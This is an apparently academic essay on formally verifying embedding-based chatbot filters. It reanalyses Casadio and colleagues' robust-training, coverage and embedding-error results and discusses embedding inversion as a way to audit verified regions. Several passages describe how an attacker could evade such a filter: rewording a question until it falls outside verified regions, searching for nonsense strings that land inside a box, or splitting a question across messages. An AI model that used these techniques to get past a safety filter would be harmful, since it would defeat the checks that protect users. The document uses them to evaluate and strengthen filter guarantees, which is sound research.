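Even with the better-shaped boxes, the baseline classifier is certified on only about one chatbot question in nine. Robust training is meant to raise this fraction by changing the classifier while keeping the regions fixed. Each round searches every region for a point that the classifier handles badly and includes these points in the training loss.

The search method is projected gradient descent. It starts at a point x(0) in the region S and repeats the step

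x(t+1) = proj_S [ x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and γ is the step size. The gradient ∇L shows, for each coordinate, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every coordinate moves by a full step. If the new point lies outside S, the projection proj_S moves it back to the nearest point inside. For a box, this means setting each coordinate that has passed a bound to the value of that bound.

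The standard version uses one step size for all coordinates, which suits a cube. The sides of a fitted box can differ widely in length, so Casadio and colleagues gave each coordinate its own step size. Suppose the first coordinate runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second from 0.10 to 0.12. A step of 0.1 is a quarter of the first range but five times the second, so the second coordinate could only jump between its bounds. With steps of 0.1 and 0.005, a quarter of each range, the search can also try points in between. If it starts at (0.3, 0.11) and the loss grows as the first coordinate rises and the second falls, it moves to (0.4, 0.105), (0.5, 0.10) and then (0.6, 0.095), which the projection moves back to (0.6, 0.10).

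Projected gradient descent gives only the loss at the worst point it finds, which may not be the worst in the region. A classifier trained with it may therefore still fail somewhere in the region, so the verifier has to check it afterwards. Jia and colleagues instead trained on an upper bound for the loss over the whole region.

Casadio and colleagues tested whether robust training helps because it supplies more examples, because those examples are adversarial, or because they come from regions built on paraphrases. They compared it with data augmentation, which adds the edited sentences themselves to the training data, and with a search inside plain cubes. The verification rates from Marabou are below. The last row of each group uses word edits for the chatbot questions and Polyjuice variants for the medical ones.

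| Training | Chatbot, cubes | Chatbot, word-edit boxes | Medical, cubes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.79% | 11.69% | 37.96% | 61.57% |
| *Variants added to the data* | | | | |
| Character noise | 0.72% | 13.90% | 1.14% | 49.65% |
| Word edits or Polyjuice | 0.24% | 11.30% | 5.77% | 38.22% |
| *Worst points found in regions* | | | | |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 18.46% | 41.93% | 62.57% | 66.22% |
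| Character-noise boxes | 7.37% | 41.93% | 51.70% | 76.58% |
| Word-edit or Polyjuice boxes | 12.17% | 45.12% | 57.45% | 82.24% |

More examples alone don't explain the effect. On the medical data, adding Polyjuice variants reduced the verification rate for Polyjuice boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%, while searching for bad points inside those boxes raised it to 82.24%. The paper's general claim that data augmentation lowers the verification rate has an exception in the chatbot data, where adding character noise slightly raised the rate for word-edit boxes.

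Casadio and colleagues attribute the success of robust training to the paraphrase-based regions. The medical results support this claim. Training in Polyjuice boxes raised the rate for those boxes by more than 20 points, compared with less than five for training in cubes. On the chatbot data, however, training in cubes built without information about paraphrases produced about 30 of the 33 points gained on word-edit boxes. Most of that improvement therefore comes from adversarial training in some region of roughly the right size.

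Training did little to make very large regions verifiable. After training on the shrunk box or on the cluster boxes, ERAN still verified none of the shrunk boxes and at most 6% of any set of cluster boxes. Training in the small cubes raised their verification rate from 88.67% to 98.22% for the chatbot questions.

Part of that last gain must come from the classifier answering "yes" more often. A rate of 98.22% means that it gets at least that share of the positive training questions right, but its accuracy on the whole training set was 93.48%, slightly lower than before. If the two classes are equally large, it was right on at most about 89% of the negative questions. The classifiers trained on word-edit and Polyjuice boxes lost only about one point of overall test accuracy, but precision on the chatbot questions fell much more in later experiments with more varied boxes.

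### Four verifiers on one set of boxes

For the best case, the medical classifier trained on Polyjuice boxes, Casadio and colleagues compared four verifiers:

| Verifier | Shape of region | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | Box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | Box | 29.10% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so the differences come from the verifiers and, in one row, from the shape. αβ-CROWN and Marabou are far ahead because they can split a problem into cases (branch and bound). Suppose a verifier must prove that the score max(x, 0) − x/2 + 0.1 is positive for x between −1 and 1. The minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. A verifier that replaces the hidden unit max(x, 0) with the simple lower bound 0 gets −x/2 + 0.1, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1, so the proof fails. Splitting at zero removes the error. The score is x/2 +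 0.1 for x ≥ 0 and −x/2 + 0.1 for x ≤ 0. Both are at least 0.1 on their ranges, so the proof succeeds.

A network with 128 hidden units could in theory require checking 2¹²⁸ cases. In a small region, most units stay on one side of zero and need no split, and the bounds settle many of the remaining cases early. In a large region, more units cross zero, so checking takes longer even when the property holds.

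Two complete verifiers must agree if both finish. The most likely explanation for the six-point difference between αβ-CROWN and Marabou is that Marabou ran out of time on some boxes. If so, its rates are lower bounds, and some of the boxes it failed to verify may contain no misclassified point. Casadio and colleagues don't separate timeouts from counterexamples. Their text also ranks Marabou above αβ-CROWN at one point, which contradicts these results.

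The choice of verifier can change which training method looks best. On the Polyjuice boxes, ERAN verified 59.76% for the classifier trained in cubes and 57.36% for the one trained in the boxes. Marabou reversed the order, with 66.22% and 82.24% respectively. An incomplete verifier's rates depend partly on how tight its bounds are for a particular network, so it is risky to compare networks by them.

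The two CORA results favour zonotopes, as Casadio and colleagues point out, but the comparison lacks a coverage figure. A tight zonotope may be easier to verify only because it is small, and it may contain hardly any new paraphrases. Without its coverage, we can't tell from the 55.73% verification rate whether the shape improves the trade-off between verification and coverage or only gives up coverage to make verification easier.

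### What the coverage figures count

The most favourable result on the chatbot data is the 47.67% coverage of word-edit boxes, but it depends heavily on the test sentences. Casadio and colleagues produced these sentences with five kinds of character edit and six kinds of word edit, and they used the same six word edits to draw the boxes. The test therefore mostly measures whether a box contains other sentences produced by the rules used to draw it. The chatbot test set has no free rephrasings, so the figure doesn't show whether the boxes cover a question such as "Am I speaking with a person?"

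Three of the word edits, which flip a negation, change a verb's number or change its tense, inevitably produce the suspected copies of sentences used to draw the boxes. As described, these rules involve no random choice, so all four applications give the same sentence, which is already in the box. If a rule finds nothing to change, it returns the original, which is also in the box. These three rules produce 12 of the 44 variants per question, which come from applying eleven kinds of edit four times each.

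The number of questions is also in doubt. The paper gives 3,400 chatbot regions, but its totals fit 2,890, which is 85% of that number and probably the training portion. For instance, the cubes with a volume of 10⁻³⁰ each have a combined volume of 2.89 × 10⁻²⁷. With 2,890 boxes, overlap alone could produce about 40% coverage under the earlier assumptions, down from about 46%. The 144,500 test variants come to exactly 50 per question, not 44, so the mix of edits is unclear. Such a round number suggests that nobody removed duplicates.

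The boxes automatically cover any test variant that is a copy. If about a quarter of the variants are copies, the boxes' coverage of the rest would be about 30%, compared with 47.67% overall. The ε = 0.05 cubes automatically cover only unchanged originals, so the copies alone could account for the boxes' nine-point lead. Coverage broken down by kind of edit would show whether they do.

The test sets also include sentences made by flipping a negation, which account for 4 of the 44 variants (9%) of each chatbot question. A box that correctly excluded sentences with the opposite meaning would have lower coverage, so coverage doesn't measure how many sentences with the same meaning a region contains.

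The make-up of the medical test set is less clear. A footnote lists twelve kinds of edit for it, including changes to negation, number and tense, but the researchers write in the main text that they left these three out for medical questions. Applying twelve kinds of edit four times each would give 48 variants per question, but the reported total works out to about 11 per question.

These figures also include variants in unverified regions. The 47.67% counts variants in all the word-edit boxes, but Marabou verified only 11.69% of the boxes before robust training and 45.12% after it. If the covered variants were spread evenly over the boxes and the boxes didn't overlap, about 5.6% of the test variants would be in verified boxes before training and 21.5% after it. The true shares are probably lower, because smaller boxes are easier to verify and hold fewer variants.

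In their later experiments, with up to 16 mixed variants per box, Casadio and colleagues did count only verified boxes. These are the results for the Sentence-BERT encoder and Marabou:

| Boxes and training | Chatbot: verified | Chatbot: coverage | Medical: verified | Medical: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variants, normal training | 2.56% | 2.85% | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| All variants, robust training | 15.92% | 19.00% | 70.61% | 70.05% |
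| Variants filtered by cosine, robust training | 21.89% | 21.65% | 73.47% | 70.60% |

Coverage is close to the verification rate in every row, apparently because the researchers tested it on the same variants they used to draw the boxes. A box around 17 points in 30 dimensions should miss many new variants, so coverage of new variants should be well below the share of verified boxes unless the boxes overlap heavily. The test sets also contain 44,013 chatbot variants and 15,530 medical ones, exactly the numbers that the researchers generated to draw the boxes. Vicuna didn't always return five rephrasings, so a fresh set would be unlikely to have the same size.

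In that case, a verified box contains all the variants of its own original, so coverage must roughly equal the verification rate. The filtered medical boxes allow a further check. The cosine filter kept 96.2% of the variants, so if verified boxes contain only those variants, coverage should be about 96.2% of 73.47%, or 70.7%. The reported figure is 70.60%. For the chatbot questions, the same calculation gives 18.9% against a reported 21.65%, and overlap between the boxes could explain the difference.

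This would also explain why coverage rose slightly when filtering made the boxes much smaller, a result that Casadio and colleagues found unexpected. They suggest that the boxes' greater precision outweighed the loss of volume. But filtering also increased the number of verified boxes. If the test variants are the ones used to draw the boxes, that increase is enough to raise coverage even if no new paraphrases fall inside them.

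A more informative measure would use only held-out paraphrases, with all copies removed, and count only regions that have a certificate:

certified coverage = |T_new ∩ (union of all S_i with v_i = 1)| / |T_new|.

Shrinking regions until they are empty can't raise this single number, and neither can enlarging them until no proof succeeds. On the original chatbot test set, it would be at most 1.95% for the small cubes and exactly 0% for the single large box. For the word-edit boxes after robust training, the published figures give only an upper limit of 47.67%, which still includes the copies.

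## Checking which sentences fall inside a region

Coverage measures how many paraphrases a region contains, but not what else is in it. A region could contain every paraphrase in a test set along with thousands of sentences that have a different meaning. An auditor can look for such sentences by testing labelled sentences, searching a large corpus, or turning vectors from inside the region back into text.

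### Testing labelled sentences

Casadio and colleagues test their regions with sentences from the opposite class. For l regions meant for one class, let V be the embeddings of test sentences that don't belong to it. Then

embedding error = (number of regions that contain at least one point of V) / l.

They also report false positives, the share of V that lies in at least one region. To build V, they generated up to 16 variants of each sentence in the negative class, 40,270 in all for the chatbot data and 12,709 for the medical data. These are the chatbot results for the Sentence-BERT encoder:

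| Boxes and training | Verified | Regions with an intruder | Test variants inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variants, normal training | 2.56% | 1 of 3,400 (0.03%) | 27 (0.07%) |
| All variants, robust training | 15.92% | 1 of 3,400 (0.03%) | 72 (0.18%) |
| Variants filtered by cosine, robust training | 21.89% | 3 of 3,400 (0.09%) | 101 (0.25%) |

With the GPT-based encoders, at most two chatbot regions contained an intruder. On the medical data, the test found none with any encoder. Casadio and colleagues conclude that embedding errors exist but don't seem severe, and that one could in theory remove the few affected regions.

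The counts seem to include only verified regions. The first two rows use the same boxes, and the classifier doesn't affect which sentences lie in a box, yet the number of variants inside rises from 27 to 72. The number rises again after filtering, even though filtering can only shrink a box and so can't let in new sentences. Both increases make sense if more training and filtering produced more verified boxes to count. In that case, the three affected regions should be compared with the roughly 744 verified ones, which gives 0.4% instead of 0.09%.

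Counting only verified regions also limits what the test can find. The classifier necessarily mislabels any point of V in a verified region, so an ordinary accuracy test on the same sentences would find every intruder that this test finds. If the medical classifier labelled all 12,709 variants correctly, the embedding error would be zero, however badly the encoder arranged the sentences. Counting intruders in all regions before verification would be more informative and would also explain some failed proofs.

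Embedding error also counts a region once, no matter how many sentences of the wrong class it contains. In the second row, all 72 variants lie in the same box. Each negative sentence has at most 16 variants, so these 72 come from at least five different sentences.

Some of the intruders in the worst case are variants of insults, such as "You a chump", from "Are you a chump?" Another comes from the question about whether a computer that feels emotions is a machine or a person, which arguably concerns the chatbot's identity. The negative training data also includes "are robot you you a", labelled negative because it is ungrammatical, although shuffling the words of "Are you a robot?" produces nearly the same string with a positive label. Some apparent intruders may therefore be labelling errors.

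The test misses sentences in the region that have the right label but a different meaning. For example, the region around a question about one tablet might also contain the same question about ten tablets. Both are medical questions, so the embedding error stays at zero.

The embedding error is zero when V is empty, and adding sentences to V can raise it but never lower it. The metric can detect sentences wrongly inside a region only if someone thought to include them in V. Most negative sentences in a dataset are probably far from any region, so a harder test would include sentences written to lie close to one, such as "Am I a robot?" and medical questions with a changed dose.

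### Searching a corpus

An auditor can check a region using sentences from a large corpus, which nobody chose with the region in mind. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) uses test sentences from a public collection of one million instructions to chatbots, which would also suit an audit of a chatbot filter. The auditor encodes the collection, draws random points inside the region and retrieves the sentences whose embeddings are nearest to each point. A person then reads the retrieved sentences that lie inside the region.

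The sentence nearest to a point in the region is often one the auditor already has. In a 30-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1, a random point is typically about 0.16 from the centre, where the original sentence lies, and about 0.22 from another random point. The search will therefore keep returning the original unless the auditor excludes it and any paraphrases used to draw the region.

Checking whether a sentence lies inside a box takes at most 60 comparisons, two for each coordinate. A computer can check a million encoded sentences this way in about a second. This finds every corpus sentence in the box, while a search from random points may miss some. Retrieval is still useful for finding sentences just outside the box, which show what a slightly larger region would include.

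Either way, the search can only find sentences in the corpus. A million instructions may include few questions about whether the chatbot is human, and hardly any of the near misses that matter most, such as "Am I a robot?" An empty result may therefore reflect the choice of corpus.

### Turning vectors back into text

Embedding inversion produces sentences instead of looking them up. Researchers developed it to study privacy, because companies often store embeddings in place of confidential texts on the assumption that nobody can read them. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is unsafe. Their method, Vec2Text, looks for the text x whose embedding E(x) has the highest cosine similarity to a given vector e. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so it works by successive corrections:

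1. A language model with about 235 million parameters guesses a text from e alone. It has learned to do this from millions of texts paired with their embeddings.
2. The encoder turns the guess into a vector ê.
3. A second model receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. The program encodes the new text and repeats the correction, for up to 50 rounds.

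A beam search improves the result by keeping several texts at once. With a beam width of b, the program writes b corrected versions of each of its b texts and keeps the b results whose embeddings are closest to e.

A text can state a different fact from the original and still have an embedding very close to the original's. In one example, the target was the embedding of a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist. The first guess had the wrong date and place of birth, and its embedding had a cosine of 0.85 with the target. The second reached 0.99 but still had the wrong day and town. The fourth matched the original sentence exactly.

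Step 2, encoding the guesses, is essential. In one comparison, Vec2Text recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds without a beam search, while a version that corrected its guesses without encoding them recovered 4.2%.

Two later studies tested the method again. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the original experiments with the published models. Elaasar and Lopes trained new ones for two commercial encoders and for GTR-base, an open encoder from the 2023 study. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly (a token is a word or word piece):

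| Study | Encoder and text | Search | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, beam search | 92.0% |
| Seputis and Langerak | GTR-base, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, beam search | 94.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, beam search | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens | 50 rounds, beam search | 8.0% |
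| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI 3-small, health instructions | 5 rounds, no beam search | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI 3-small, general instructions | 5 rounds, no beam search | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base, general instructions | 5 rounds, no beam search | 11.1% |

Elaasar and Lopes used a much weaker search, so their lower rates from 2026 don't show that newer encoders are harder to invert. In the original study, the beam search alone raised the rate for GTR-base from 40.6% to 92.0%. Elaasar and Lopes tested instructions of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a question to a chatbot, so their results are more relevant to an audit than those for longer passages. Morris and colleagues also recovered 66% of a set of short questions, averaging 16 tokens, that the inverter had not seen in training.

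An inverter needs to be trained on texts about as long as the ones it will invert. The ada-002 inverter for 32-token texts was never released, so Seputis and Langerak used the 128-token one, which recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts. An auditor would therefore want an inverter trained on short questions.

Other recent methods drop part of the procedure. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't train an inverter. A general language model proposes words, and the program keeps those that bring the text's embedding closer to the target. The final texts have an average cosine of only 0.64 to 0.75 with the target, depending on the encoder and dataset. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, fills in all the words in parallel and never encodes the result. The paper reports that 76% to 81% of tokens were correct, but this was on the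 training data, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new texts.

### From a vector to a verdict

An inverter can be used to audit a region in five steps:

1. Draw a random point z in the region.
2. Invert z to get a text t.
3. Encode t.
4. Check whether E(t) lies in the region. If it doesn't, discard t.
5. If it does, have a person judge whether t means the same as the original sentence.

Any intruder found this way is a counterexample even if the inverter is unreliable, because anyone can encode the text and confirm that it lies in the region. A bad inverter only makes the audit miss intruders.

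An auditor has an easier task than an attacker, who may have to pay for every query or avoid detection. According to Elaasar and Lopes, training both models for GTR-base took about 32 hours on five GPUs.

Most draws are likely to fail at step 4, because a text has to match the target very closely. Suppose that embeddings have length 1 and 384 coordinates, and that the region is a cube with sides of 0.1 in 30 of them. If E(t) has a cosine of 0.99 with z, the distance between them is about 0.14. Spread evenly over all 384 coordinates, this is an error of 0.0072 in each. The chance that such an error doesn't push a random point of the cube outside is

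(1 − 0.072)³⁰ ≈ 0.11.

At a cosine of 0.7, which is typical of Zero2Text, the error per coordinate is 0.040, and the chance falls to about 3 in 10 million. Both figures are probably optimistic, because embeddings vary most in these 30 coordinates, which are therefore likely to have more than an even share of the error.

Many points in a region are also far from the embedding of any text. For example, the midpoint of two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6 has a squared length of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/4 = 0.8, so its length is about 0.89. If the encoder gives every text an embedding of length 1, every embedding is at least about 0.11 from this midpoint. The auditor could rescale the midpoint to length 1, but the rescaled point might fall outside the region.

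Experiments with noise suggest that inverters handle such points badly. Morris and colleagues added random noise to GTR-base embeddings and scored the text Vec2Text recovered with BLEU, which measures shared word sequences from 0 to 100. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate lowered the score from 80 to 72, and noise of 0.01 lowered it to 10. Over 768 coordinates, these levels move a vector by about 0.03 and 0.28. A random point in the cube above falls between these distances, at about 0.16 from the cube's centre. Seputis and Langerak found that rounding the coordinates to 8 bits also reduced the score considerably, for example from 59 to 19 on one dataset.

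Noise of 0.01 hardly affected searches for related documents, though, so the retrieval audit should still work for points that an inverter can't handle. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on noisy vectors might make the inverter more robust. Their scores also measure recovery of one particular text, while any text inside the region is enough for an audit. An auditor needs the share of random points for which the procedure returns such a text, which the published recovery rates don't provide.

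Dimension reduction causes a further problem. The region fixes 30 coordinates, but an inverter trained on full embeddings needs 384 numbers, so the auditor has to fill in the 354 free directions. One option is to copy them from the original sentence x₀. If z_j is the drawn value in direction q_j and z₀_j is the original's value, the inverter receives

x = x₀ + (z₁ − z₀₁)q₁ + … + (z₃₀ − z₀₃₀)q₃₀.

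The audit is then biased towards texts that resemble the original in every other direction, although texts that differ greatly in those directions can also lie in the region. Alternatively, the auditor can train an inverter on the 30 coordinates alone. Many different texts may share nearly the same 30 values, and the inverter will tend to return the most ordinary of them, so the audit will tend to miss the strange ones.

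Starting from text avoids both problems. If y is the reduced embedding of a text and the box runs from a_j to b_j in coordinate j, the distance from the text to the box is

d = √( Σ max(a_j − y_j, y_j − b_j, 0)² ).

This is zero exactly when the text lies in the box. A language model can propose changes to a sentence, and the program can keep those that reduce d. Zero2Text does much the same for a single vector, but here any position in the box will do, and the free directions don't matter. Starting from sentences with a different meaning can steer the search towards intruders. The search doesn't sample at random, so it can't estimate how common intruders are, but one intruder is enough to refute the claim that the region contains only paraphrases.

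Nobody appears to have published an inversion audit of verified regions. Such an audit is possible even though the encoder has no exact inverse, because an approximate one is enough. Inversion work mostly tests embeddings of real texts. One exception is *inversedMixup* (2026), which decodes mixtures of embeddings into new training sentences. It trains a small adaptor that passes the vector to a language model as if it were a word. Mixtures of paraphrase embeddings lie in their convex hull, so a similar decoder could be a starting point for an audit.

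### What 300 clean samples show

Suppose that an audit yields 300 independent valid samples, meaning texts that lie in the region, and none is an intruder. If the true share of intruders among such samples is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p for which the chance is still at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of samples are intruders. For n samples, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. Discarded texts don't count toward n. If only 11% of draws are valid, as in the calculation above, 300 valid samples take about 2,800 draws.

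The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the samples, which depends on how the auditor draws points and which texts the inverter tends to produce. If the inverter turns most points into "Are you a robot?", the 300 samples may contain only a few distinct sentences. The limit is still correct, but it provides very little information about the rest of the region and doesn't measure how often users will type an intruder.

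A corpus search limits the rate of intruders under a more natural distribution. If one million independently collected instructions contain no intruder, then fewer than 3 in a million instructions of that kind are intruders in the region. Intruders could still be a large share of the sentences the region catches, because genuine paraphrases of one question are rare too. If the region catches ten genuine paraphrases per million instructions, intruders could make up 3 of every 13 sentences it catches, or 23%.

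The limit is weaker if the judge makes mistakes. If the person reading the samples misses one in five of the sentences that don't belong in the region, 300 apparently clean samples only show that the share of such sentences is below about 1.2%. The annotators who checked paraphrases for Casadio and colleagues disagreed often enough to make this a realistic concern.

With many regions, the auditor has to decide whether the limit applies to the average region or to every region. If each sample comes from one of 744 verified regions picked at random, a 1% limit applies only to the average share of intruders, and seven regions could still contain nothing but intruders. To claim at 95% overall confidence that every region is below 1%, the auditor needs about 960 clean samples from each, or some 710,000 human judgements.

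### Unrelated texts with similar embeddings

Random sampling is least likely to find unrelated texts whose embeddings nearly match that of the original sentence. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such collisions can occur even between texts with no words in common. They saw no sign of collisions in their own experiments and suggest that either none exist there or the inverter learns to avoid generating them. If it does avoid them, an audit that uses an inverter trained on natural text could miss this whole class of unrelated texts.

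Collisions should be easier to find in a reduced space, because only 30 coordinates have to agree, and only to within the width of the box. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ strings of ten words. The word-edit boxes for the chatbot questions together occupy about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box around the training data. If the strings were spread evenly over that larger box, each word-edit box would contain roughly 10¹⁹ of them, nearly all nonsense.

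The strings aren't spread evenly, and the estimate is less reliable than it looks because a factor of 10¹⁹ in 30 dimensions is only about 4 per coordinate. Nonsense may well cluster elsewhere, leaving many boxes empty. Ordinary users would rarely type a nonsense string, but an attacker with access to the encoder could search for one by reducing d. If that string lies in a verified region, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will treat it as a paraphrase of the original question.

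## What a certificate over a frozen encoder guarantees

Let N be the classifier, S a region and c a label. A verifier that succeeds on S has proved that

for every vector x in S, N(x) = c.

If the embedding E(s) of a sentence s lies in S, then E(s) is one of these vectors, so

for every sentence s with E(s) in S, N(E(s)) = c.

For this second statement to hold, the encoder only has to give the same sentence the same vector every time. E stands for every step between the text and the classifier, including the reduction to 30 coordinates. The statement applies even to misspelled questions and nonsense strings if their embeddings lie in S. It also assumes that the deployed classifier computes exactly the function that the verifier checked, including rounding.

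A change to the encoder doesn't affect the proof about N and S, but it changes which sentences the proof covers. Even storing the encoder's weights at lower precision could move a sentence's embedding across a nearby face of the box.

### From the network to the chatbot

A disclosure law requires more than this, namely that the chatbot admits to being a machine whenever a user asks. Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof of such a system-level property into three lemmas:

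- The network has a certain property, such as giving label c throughout S.
- Any network with that property gives the right answers about real inputs when combined with the encoder.
- Any system that receives those right answers behaves as required.

A certificate proves only a lemma about the network, not the link between the network's inputs and real ones. That link is easy to establish for a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The network must respond correctly whenever the current and previous sensor readings both put the car within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road. The "encoder" converts a reading x in metres to (x + 4)/8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. A box with these bounds in both dimensions contains exactly the encoded pairs of readings that the requirement covers.

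For text, this link requires the encoder to map every question about the chatbot's identity into a verified region, and c must be the correct label for every sentence mapped there. Neither condition follows from a proof about N. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that specification languages should let users include the embedding function in a specification. For the car, this takes one line. For text, the user could state the function completely by writing out a transformer with 22 million parameters, but would still have to specify the set of paraphrases.

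The lemma about the surrounding system depends on how the chatbot uses the label. Casadio and colleagues suggest sending flagged questions to a tightly controlled rule-based program. If that program always gives the same truthful reply, one can check this step by reading the code. If the label only adds an instruction to a language model's prompt, the model may not follow it. The certificate also doesn't help if a user splits the question across two messages and the filter classifies each one separately.

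### A lower bound on accuracy

Despite these gaps, a certificate does imply something about accuracy. Let V be the union of all regions with a certificate for label c, and let T be a random paraphrase that deserves this label, drawn from any distribution. T receives the correct label whenever its embedding lies in V, so

P(N(E(T)) = c) ≥ P(E(T) ∈ V).

The right-hand side is the certified coverage for that distribution. The inequality holds regardless of how N behaves outside V. If the distribution also produces sentences whose correct label isn't c, the guaranteed share of correct labels is lower by the probability of drawing such a sentence inside V.

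Certified coverage has to be measured directly, because multiplying the verification rate by the coverage of all regions can give a badly wrong answer. **The numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose that a verifier succeeds on 40 of 100 regions, and that 500 of 1,000 test paraphrases lie in some region. The verification rate is 40%, the coverage is 50% and their product is 20%. If no regions overlap, all of the following cases fit these figures:

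| Distribution of the 500 paraphrases | In verified regions | In unverified regions | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even across regions | 200 | 300 | 20% |
| Mostly in unverified regions | 50 | 450 | 5% |
| Mostly in verified regions | 450 | 50 | 45% |

Let p_i be the share of paraphrases in region i, and let v_i be 1 if the region has a certificate and 0 otherwise. For l regions that don't overlap,

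certified coverage = verification rate × coverage + l × Cov(v, p),

where Cov is the covariance across regions. The product is therefore right only when verified regions hold as many paraphrases on average as the others. Large boxes tend to hold more paraphrases and are harder to verify, which makes the covariance negative and the product too high. Overlap can have the opposite effect, because a paraphrase that lies in both a verified and an unverified box still has a guarantee.

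### The region as a classifier

Suppose that N labels 930 of the 1,000 invented paraphrases correctly. This count already includes every paraphrase in a verified region, whether there are 50, 200 or 450 of them. The same is true of any sample, so certified coverage can never exceed N's measured accuracy on the same sentences. Measuring coverage doesn't save work either, because a sentence must be encoded to check whether it lies in a region, and running the small classifier on the encoding takes almost no extra time.

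Published results show how loose the bound can be. For the robustly trained classifiers with filtered variants, Casadio and colleagues report certified coverage of 21.65% for the chatbot questions and 70.60% for the medical ones. The same classifiers had recall of 94.12% and 94.93% when tested directly on altered test sentences. Recall is the share of sentences deserving the label that receive it. A footnote in the paper swaps the definitions of precision and recall, but the results fit the usual ones. The comparison is rough because certified coverage of new sentences is probably lower than the reported coverage.

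A more basic objection is that a certificate only proves that N agrees with another classifier, the rule "give label c to every sentence whose embedding lies in S", wherever that rule assigns c. It doesn't prove that the rule is any good. Casadio and colleagues raised a similar objection to small cubes in their ANTONIO paper. Boxes around paraphrases contain more sentences, but the objection also applies to them.

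Kezins and colleagues drew their boxes around the internal vectors of 9,900 toxic prompts and tested them as classifiers on 100 other toxic prompts and 100 harmless ones. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of the toxic test prompts. The box for GPT-2 contained 83%, but it also contained 44 of the harmless prompts, and a certificate for this box would have proved that the filter blocks all 44. They report its precision as 56% because they define precision as the share of harmless prompts that a box excludes. Under the usual definition, it would be about 65%.

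A filter can also guarantee the label without a verifier, by answering c if the embedding lies in any of the regions and giving N's answer otherwise. Every region then has the right label, including those for which the proof failed. Checking 3,400 boxes takes at most 204,000 comparisons per message, far less work than running the encoder. Casadio and colleagues suggest a similar combination of the classifier and the verified regions for future filters. But adding verified regions changes none of N's answers, because N already gives c everywhere in them, so only unverified regions can make a difference. A box around the whole class, or around the whole space, would guarantee even more but flag more harmless messages. The hard part is therefore finding a region that contains the right sentences, rather than guaranteeing its label.

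### Inputs that nobody sampled

The usual reply is that a proof covers inputs that a test would never include. If N labels 1,000 sampled paraphrases correctly, its error rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for sentences drawn in the same way. An attacker can instead search for the rare failures. A verified region contains no failures for the attacker to find.

A guarantee based on a distribution lacks this advantage. Kezins and colleagues also calculated guarantees of this kind, by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the vectors of toxic prompts. The last layer of their filters computes a weighted sum, so each Gaussian gives a normally distributed score with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the score exceeds the threshold z₀ is

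1 − Φ((z₀ − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0 (invented values), this is 97.7%. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, they report certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold until it caught every toxic prompt in the evaluation set raised its figure to 100%. These percentages apply to prompts that follow the fitted mixture, which an attacker has no reason to do.

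The reply is correct, but it helps little when certified coverage is low, because the attacker can choose a wording outside the verified regions. N's recall of 94.12% on chatbot questions means that it misses about one altered question in 17. If an attacker's rewordings resembled these test sentences and were independent, about 17 attempts would be enough on average. The proof doesn't change this average, since all the misses lie outside the verified regions. An attacker who knew the regions could skip every sentence inside them. If the published coverage is accurate, this would reduce the average number of attempts from 17 to 13 for chatbot questions and from 20 to 6 for medical ones.

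The reply would be much stronger if the attacker's inputs had to stay inside the region. Synonym boxes guarantee this for every permitted substitution, but a single new typing error can move a sentence's embedding out of its box. Ruling that out would require verifying the encoder too.

For a short list of edits, exhaustive testing gives a better guarantee than a certified region. "Are you a robot?" has 16 characters, so replacing one of them with a lower-case letter gives at most 16 × 26 = 416 strings. Replacing two gives at most another 81,120. A computer can run all of these through the encoder and the classifier, which gives a complete proof for that list. A region is useful only for sets too large to enumerate, but nobody can show that the embeddings of the sentences in those sets fall inside the region.

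### Blocking and allowing

How much harm an intruder does depends on what the label c triggers. Casadio and colleagues contrast a region verified as dangerous, where an intruder is a harmless sentence that the filter wrongly censors, with a region verified as safe, where a dangerous sentence gets through. The two kinds of error swap places:

| Verified label | Intruder in the region | Paraphrase outside the region |
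|---|---|---|
| Block | The filter certainly blocks a harmless message | The filter may let a dangerous message through |
| Allow | The filter certainly lets a dangerous message through | The filter may block a harmless message |

For a "block" label, coverage matters most for safety, and intruders mainly cause inconvenience. Casadio and colleagues verify only the classes that the filter should catch, because they would rather have a chatbot refuse some unimportant questions than miss a critical one. The filter has no false negatives inside the verified regions, so the remaining risk comes from sentences outside them.

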